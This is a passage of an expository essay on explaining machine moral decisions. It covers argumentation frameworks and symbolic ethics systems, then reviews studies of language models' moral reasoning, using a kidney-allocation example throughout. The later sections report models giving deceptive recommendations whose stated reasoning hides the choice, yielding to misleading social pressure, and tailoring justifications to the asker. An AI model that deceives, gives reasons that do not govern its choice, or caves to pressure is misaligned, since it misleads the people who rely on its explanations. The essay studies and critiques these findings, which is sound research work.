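Liao and colleagues found that the care robot couldn't yet explain its own actions, because much of what it relied on was only implicit in the tree and the principle. They propose translating this knowledge into formal argumentation, a branch of AI for reasoning with incomplete or conflicting information. In the version they use, an argument derives a conclusion from assumptions using rules, and it attacks another argument if its conclusion contradicts one of that argument's assumptions. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack one another and they counterattack every argument that attacks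 any of them.

The kidney patient's complaint fits this scheme. The first argument is that she should get an offer because she has waited a long time and would benefit greatly, assuming there is no decisive reason against it. A second argument attacks this assumption on the ground that poor follow-up will reduce her benefit. If there are no further arguments, the attack succeeds and she gets no offer. But the second argument depends on the assumption that the doctors ignored follow-up when they estimated her benefit. If their notes show that they allowed for it, this provides a third argument, which defeats the second and so defends the first. The hospital could then explain an offer by citing the objection and the fact that answered it.

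Sometimes neither of two conflicting arguments defeats the other. In a standard example, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. The argument that Nixon was a pacifist and the argument that he wasn't each belong to some acceptable set of arguments, but neither belongs to every acceptable set. Researchers in this field call an argument "skeptically justified" if it belongs to every such set of the kind they are considering. This means only that the argument survives the attacks entered into the system. If nobody enters the fact about the doctors' notes, the case for refusing the patient is "justified" in this sense even if the refusal is unfair.

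*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) outlines a design for machines that can give moral reasons for their actions. In its example, a hospital robot has enough power to resuscitate a patient but not to reach its charging station afterwards. If several more emergencies are likely, recharging first may have the higher expected value. The paper argues that the robot should save the patient anyway, partly because people wouldn't trust one that didn't. The design therefore ranks moral principles and uses them to restrict the robot's options.

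This robot can't determine from a patient's request how urgent the request is, and therefore which principle applies. It constructs an argument for each possibility and weighs it by the probability of that possibility and the importance of the principle. The record of these arguments would serve as the explanation. According to the paper, arguments reconstructed afterwards for a black box might only rationalise its decision.

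### What the approach gains and what it costs

All three designs report reasons that helped determine the choice, so they avoid a central weakness of post hoc methods. Each reason also comes with conditions and applies to every case that meets them, whereas the LIME weights were right about the first kidney patient but wrong about the second. If the hospital derived its 20-point deduction from a stated moral principle, the patient could dispute that principle as well as the formula.

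She could also dispute how someone had described her case, which can matter as much as the principle. In the trolley model, refraining doesn't cause the five deaths because the modeller didn't list them among its effects. If the modeller had listed them, the do-no-harm principle would forbid both actions. Philosophers have long argued about whether letting people die amounts to causing their deaths, but here the modeller decides the question before the program starts. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the related concern that people must build HERA's causal models in advance and the agent can't revise them when circumstances change.

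Dennis and Fisher found the same dependence on ready-made descriptions in other systems. One of the earliest was an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which could veto an attack that broke the laws of war. Its designers assumed that it could identify targets accurately, and their test scenarios supplied that information. In a real robot, a neural network might have to judge whether someone is a combatant or whether a patient has refused his medicine, and the system's readable argument would then depend on the network's opaque classification.

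Writing a moral principle in words or symbols doesn't guarantee that a machine will apply it as people meant it. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) discuss this as the "Interpretation Problem", meaning that any symbol given to a machine has endless possible interpretations. They prefer hybrid systems, which start from a moral framework and also learn from data, to systems that do only one of these.

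### Verdicts and the considerations behind them

The do-no-harm explanation for not pulling the lever mentions the one death but omits the five lives that pulling would save. Many people would say that those lives count in favour of pulling even if pulling is wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, provide terms for this distinction. "Overall" categories, such as right or permissible, give the final assessment of an action. "Contributory" categories, such as being a reason for or against an action, affect that assessment but do not determine it.

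In their example, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but could save a drowning child instead. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why you should apologise to your friend. An explanation that gave only the stronger reason would leave out the promise. GenEth's duty scores show outweighed reasons like this, whereas HERA's reasons for a do-no-harm verdict do not.

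The distinction also separates two kinds of justification people might want. The child's danger explains why saving her is right overall. Explaining why her danger is a reason at all requires a moral theory, which might appeal to the bad consequences of her death or to respect for her dignity. People can therefore agree on the first explanation while disagreeing about the second. In the kidney hospital's case, people might likewise widely agree that expected benefit counts without agreeing on why.

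Knoks and Slavkovik apply these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The reward is a single number that combines different reasons, such as promises and harms, without keeping them distinct. Such a program can therefore justify its choice only by the uninformative statement that "it maximized the reward".

Knoks and Slavkovik examine three attempts to build moral agents using rewards. In one, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, and learns that it should ask first. If the answer is "kill", killing earns the higher reward, so it is right by the system's own standard. In another, a program learns from demonstrations to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The rewards it infers mix moral penalties with points for playing well, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude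 that there is no principled basis for calling any of its behaviour moral.

They prefer the third, which gives each value its own reward and ranks the values. The agent satisfies the highest value as far as it can before it considers the next. This allows for several kinds of reason, but the ranking never changes, even though which value matters more can depend on the situation. A child's welfare outweighs a dinner promise when the child is drowning, but a promise might matter more than a small benefit to a child.

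### How people decide who should get a kidney

Many proposals for moral AI would take the weights from the public. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) examined whether the simple models in these proposals resemble the way people decide. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients should matter, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their choices. The patients differed in characteristics such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents.

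The participants' reasoning often didn't fit a weighted sum. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts. One participant treated having dependents as a yes/no matter, because she thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, having learned that patients on dialysis live for 5–10 years on average. For others, the importance of one fact depended on another, which a weighted sum can't represent. For example, dependents might matter only if the patient was young.

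Participants also followed different procedures. Some ignored small differences and decided by the most important fact that remained, while others gave each patient points. Many thought assigning weights best described their method, but they could rank the facts only roughly and couldn't give exact weights. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Four changed their minds during the interview, some because explaining why something mattered led them to doubt that it did.

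Keswani and colleagues conclude that "interpretability by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making". A person can read every weight in a linear model and still find that it handles the facts quite differently than she would. They don't recommend black boxes either, since neural networks also process information differently from people. Rules can express thresholds, but covering every situation might take an impractical number of them, so Keswani and colleagues suggest combining rules with weighted sums.

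The sample was small, and the researchers didn't fit any models to the answers. A weighted sum might still predict most people's choices, even if they don't make them that way. People's descriptions of how they choose may also be wrong, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest. The evidence is also stronger against weighted sums than against interpretable models in general. For example, the invented kidney formula includes an interaction and is still easy to read.

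A hospital has to treat all its patients by one standard, and 20 people with 20 different procedures don't provide one. It therefore doesn't necessarily need a model that decides as people do. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. Participants could hear objections to their reasons before anyone turned those reasons into rules. Some might at first approve the deduction for poor follow-up, then reconsider after hearing from patients in the badly served districts.

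## What tests of language models' moral reasons have found

Unlike HERA, a language model can assess a kidney patient's case without anyone translating it into symbols or choosing a moral principle. Given her file, it can write several paragraphs about scarcity, fairness between districts and respect for patients, and then recommend an offer or a refusal. These paragraphs contain normative reasons, but the recommendation may not follow from them. Researchers therefore have to test whether it does, and whether the reasons are good.

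An argument for refusing the patient could be faulty in three ways. It might cite considerations that her doctors wouldn't have mentioned, it might have had no influence on the recommendation, or it might be a bad argument. Evidence of one fault is not evidence of the others. For example, a model could base its recommendation on an unfamiliar but excellent reason, or it could give a reason that every doctor would accept but base its recommendation on something else.

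### Reasons that differ from people's

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models give for the same verdicts. The study used 500 short cases from ETHICS, a popular collection of moral questions, with 100 each on commonsense morality, duties, justice, overall welfare and character. Seven models judged each case, as did three people from a pool of five. When a person or model judged an action in a commonsense case to be wrong, they also selected one or more of ten principles that it violated, such as avoiding harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect.

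The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, gave the same verdict as the human majority in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. To compare the principles, Machidon and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, the number of principles that both parties selected divided by the number that at least one of them selected:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a man breaks a promise to drive his friend to hospital. A person selects promise-keeping and harm, and a model selects harm and respect. They share one of the three principles selected, so the overlap is 1/3, even though both consider the action wrong. The table shows the average overlap for principles, and the share of pairs that agreed when they had to choose a single reason.

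| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duty cases (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong with an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in justice cases (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Models and people have an overlap of 0.350 despite 88% agreement on verdicts, but two people only reach 0.420. Most of the mismatch between people and models is therefore of a kind that also exists among people. The 0.350 is an average over all seven models, including four open ones that mostly matched the majority verdict less often, so it doesn't describe the strongest three alone.

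In the last column, the strongest models' principles overlapped with one another far more than people's did, even though the models come from three different companies. A hospital that consulted all three about its kidney formula would probably hear fewer distinct moral concerns than it would from three members of the public.

Across the duty cases, people most often classified excuses as "irrelevant" (37.9%), whereas the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In one case, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies that he isn't, because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. "Irrelevant" is the better reason for rejecting it, since stealing a car is wrong but has no bearing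 on the toll.

In another case, a seller thinks he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but the strongest models didn't. The three people's agreement doesn't settle who is right, and plenty of people would side with the models because the customer has already paid for the truck. The human answers also came from only five annotators with a broadly Central European background, so they are a poor guide to what people in general think, let alone to what is right.

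A person and a model that agree about a case for different reasons can disagree once the facts change. If the friend had told the man not to bother driving him, the man would have broken no promise, but the friend might still come to harm. A person who objected only to the broken promise would then disagree with a model that objected only to the harm.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar split in judgments of character. Their case was a doctor who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Reporting the fraud raised the smaller group's character ratings by 1.23 points on average, and each model's by between 0.62 and 2.61 points.

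People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more motivated to help others than one who kept quiet (−0.01), but as more hostile towards colleagues (+0.66). Every model rated the reporting doctor's wish to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. Because the doctor is fictional, nobody can check which ratings of the motives were right. But a hospital that used a model to predict its staff's reaction to a whistleblower might overlook their suspicion of hostility, even if the model predicted their overall verdict correctly.

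### High scores for moral reasoning

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, in which people reason about punishment and self-interest (Stages 1 and 2), social expectations and rules (Stages 3 and 4), and abstract principles such as universal rights (Stages 5 and 6). Thirteen models answered six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Each model answered each dilemma in three ways: directly, after reasoning step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher.

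Kasat and colleagues report that 86% of more than 600 answers from language models were at Stages 5 and 6, and 10% were at Stage 4. Their reference figures for people are about 20% and 50%, respectively. They suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

The evidence for high-stage language is fairly good, but the judges that assigned the stages were three other language models, and no people checked their scores. The judges' average scores were close, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they could still have disagreed about individual answers. If similar training has biased the judges towards talk of dignity and rights, they may all have overrated it. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that the top stages closely resemble what developers train models to produce.

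The human baseline is even weaker. The paper gives rounded percentages and attributes its reference distribution partly to the Moral Machine project, which recorded people's choices rather than their reasoning. No people answered the same six dilemmas under the same conditions, so the contrast with human reasoning depends on outside figures that may not be comparable.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each model's distribution of stages is from the human reference. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, in its usual form, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. One figure gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across the models, while another puts every model above 0.60, with an average of 0.71. The paper's pooled percentages give about 0.36, though individual models can be further from the reference than the pooled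 distribution. The main table puts 10% of all answers at Stage 4, but a later chart shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, which would be under 2% overall. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the general finding still holds, because the later chart would put even more answers at the top stages.

Kasat and colleagues also infer too much from how little the scores varied between dilemmas. They describe the responses as "logically indistinguishable" and conclude that the models weren't adapting to the problem. But the models nearly always favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas and following it in the doctor's dilemma. Someone who reasons from principles about both theft and honesty would get the same stage for each while making quite different arguments, so a uniform stage score can't be used to distinguish this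 person from a model that repeats the same phrases.

The paper's most serious criticism is that some models, particularly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons at Kohlberg's Stage 5 or 6 for actions that fit Stage 3 or 4. If those reasons favoured a different action, this would be strong evidence that they hadn't determined the choice. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and reasons at different stages can support the same action. One of the paper's analyses assumes that high-stage reasoning should lead to rule-breaking, although a strict Kantian would follow the rule against lying because of a highly abstract principle. To establish a mismatch, researchers would have to read each argument and work out which action it supports.

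### Reasons that may not govern the choice

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Think Before You Lie*. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers took long pieces of reasoning by Gemma 27B, half ending in an honest recommendation and half in a deceptive one. They cut off each piece before it revealed the recommendation and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, predict whether it would be honest or deceptive.

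Gemini read the reasoning without its final part and correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations, but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. Yuan and colleagues call the second figure no better than chance, which slightly understates how informative the reasoning was. With 100 pieces of each kind, Gemini would have predicted deception 56 times and been right 53 times. It would have predicted honesty in the other 47 deceptive cases. Many pieces set out the pros and cons of both options without arguing for either. The missing part might have contained the decisive argument, but someone who read only the first thousand words or so would often have been misled.

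Reasoning nevertheless made the models more honest than answering immediately, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Yuan and colleagues think this is partly because honest answers are more stable. When they reworded a dilemma, had the model answer again or added random noise to its activations, deceptive answers changed far more often than honest ones. Writing almost anything before answering may therefore give a model more chances to switch from a deceptive answer to an honest one. If they are right, a hospital could get better recommendations by having a model reason first, and still be wrong to present that reasoning as the basis for the recommendations.

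Models also tend to give different reasons before a decision than after it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 versions of a dilemma about whom a self-driving car should save. Another model sorted their reasons into sixteen kinds, half about consequences, such as saving more lives, and half about duties and fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable. The reasons that models wrote before deciding were mostly about duties, while those they wrote afterwards were mostly about consequences. A patient who received only the later explanation could therefore misjudge which moral theory had featured in the reasoning. The reasons may also depend on who is asking. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Simmons (2022) in which models adapted their moral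 justifications to the person's apparent identity.

Wu's experiments showed that models often abandon a choice when someone objects. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models yield more readily to pressure towards the right answer than towards the wrong one. They asked nine models 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions with a note that experts or most respondents favoured one option, without giving any arguments for it. The experiment produced 972,000 responses in total.

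Their measure is

A = BCR / HCR,

where BCR is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects after a helpful note, and HCR is the share of initially right answers that it abandons after a misleading one. With strongly worded notes, A averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. On moral questions, the models followed 36.8% of helpful notes and 37.1% of misleading ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

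The models' low accuracy before any pressure is a serious problem for this conclusion. Their answers to the moral questions matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the "right" and "wrong" ones are two random halves of its answers, and notes written to make it switch should work equally often on both. A would then be about 1 no matter how sensibly the model responded to pressure.

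The low accuracy is suspicious, because every model in Machidon and colleagues' experiment agreed with people on more than 78% of cases from the same collection. Kim and Flanigan's counts imply that even on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, their answers matched the labels only about 51% of the time. The models may have shared a preference for one option letter, or there may have been an error in turning the questions into pairs of options. The factual result is less general than the average suggests, since three of the nine models had an A below 1.

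The experiment shows that a bare appeal to authority or popularity can change many moral answers, although the models are older and their results varied widely. After strongly worded misleading notes, GPT-4o changed 13.1% of its initially "right" answers and GPT-4o-mini changed 68.2%. Asking the models for one or two sentences of reasoning before they answered raised the average share changed from 37.1% to 50.7%, even though they were instructed to ignore irrelevant social noise.

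Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 pieces of reasoning from cases in which models had given in to misleading notes. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the note had influenced the reasoning itself. One model argued that staying up late to help your boss is morally acceptable because it is commonly accepted at work. In another 16.0%, the reasoning supported the original answer but the model gave the other one. The doubts about the labels apply here too, because the classification depends on which answer was right. Still, the boss example shows how a model could turn a note that the transplant committee favours refusal into an apparently independent argument for refusing the patient.

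### Moral theories inside the model

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, its activations might reveal more. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 moral cases in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step drew on each. The theory with the most points changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of transitions from one step to the next, and stayed the same throughout in only about one in six pieces of reasoning.

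This is less chaotic than it sounds, since a leading theory chosen at random at each step would change 80% of the time. The leading theory often had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a change of theory. At the third step, the models were instructed to consider several perspectives, which may be why all three leaned towards utilitarianism there.

For the two models with public weights, Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict the mixture of theories from the activations at the end of each step. The best probe for Llama used layer 63 of 81, and the best for Qwen used layer 17. Their errors were 16.8% to 22.2% lower than those of a baseline that used only the step number, so the activations contain information about the theories in the text. But the researchers recorded these activations after the model had written the text, so a probe might only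 be detecting words the model had just used.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points out that an internal component that makes a model call a theft "justified" rather than "wrong" might respond to the moral content, to any judgment about what people should do, or merely to a cue word. It therefore compares moral cases with matters of etiquette and prudence in 14 models. Without controls like these, a hospital might identify a "moral" feature in its model that responds just as strongly to breaches of etiquette.

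Huang and colleagues also tested whether the information makes a difference by adding a direction to the activations that distinguishes reasoning led by one theory from reasoning that switches between theories. Before the intervention, both models answered slightly more accurately when their reasoning had stuck to one theory. The intervention widened this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but removed it in Llama, where it went from 1.3 to −0.2. The comparison also mixes full-precision models with compressed ones, so it doesn't establish that the theories in the text determine the verdict.

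Their last experiment gave models arguments for changing their judgments. Models whose reasoning had switched between moral theories reported changing or modifying their judgment in 88.3% of trials, compared with 68.3% for those that had kept to one theory. This is some evidence that consistent reasoning helps a model keep its judgment under persuasion, but it comes from only 40 pieces of reasoning, each tested against three kinds of persuasion. When the argument appealed to authority, even models that had kept to one theory reported changing or modifying their judgment 95% of the time.

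### Whether the reasons are good

People often rate models' moral arguments highly, and none of the findings above shows that the arguments are bad. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites Dillion and colleagues (2025) as finding that people may consider models' moral justifications and advice as good as those of professional ethicists, or better. Kasat and colleagues describe a study by Garcia and colleagues (2024) in which evaluators preferred models' moral judgments to people's and could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. These results are good evidence that models' reasons are plausible, but weaker evidence that they are sound, because people in other experiments readily accepted moral advice with or without an argument.

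*MoReBench* (2025) scores models' reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios, rather than their verdicts, against more than 23,000 human-written criteria for what good reasoning should include. Huang and colleagues report that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria. *MoReBench* found shortcomings in leading models that were hard to predict from the models' size or their scores on other reasoning tests. A model that excels at mathematics may therefore still leave out considerations that matter to a patient.

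A low score might also mean that a model reasoned well but omitted something on the list. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines whether such tests overlook abilities that models already have. It has models write criteria for 100 of the *MoReBench* cases, as the human philosophers did, and checks whether the models' lists include each point the philosophers made. This is a fairer test of whether a model can recognise the relevant considerations, but it can't show that the model will use them when it decides.

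Other evidence suggests that reasoning can improve moral answers. Huang and colleagues had six OpenAI models judge 100 cases. The models worked either with or without a fixed series of steps, and either chose freely among moral theories or were limited to one. Their answers matched the benchmark 60.8% of the time when they used the steps and chose freely, but only 53.4% to 54.0% of the time in the other three conditions. Switching between theories is therefore not a fault in itself. A doctor who considers both the expected benefit of a transplant and whether it is fair to penalise a district may reason better than one who considers only the benefit.

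Kasat and colleagues cite An and Du (2025), who trained models with reinforcement learning on structured examples of moral reasoning and found that this can improve the models' decisions on kinds of cases not in the training data. This counts against the view that models can only learn moral phrases. But the decisions could improve without following from the stated reasons, as honesty seems to have improved in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The hospital could test for this by changing a fact presented as decisive in the model's explanation. If the model recommended refusing the kidney patient because she lacked follow-up care, it should reconsider once her file states that a nurse will visit her every week.
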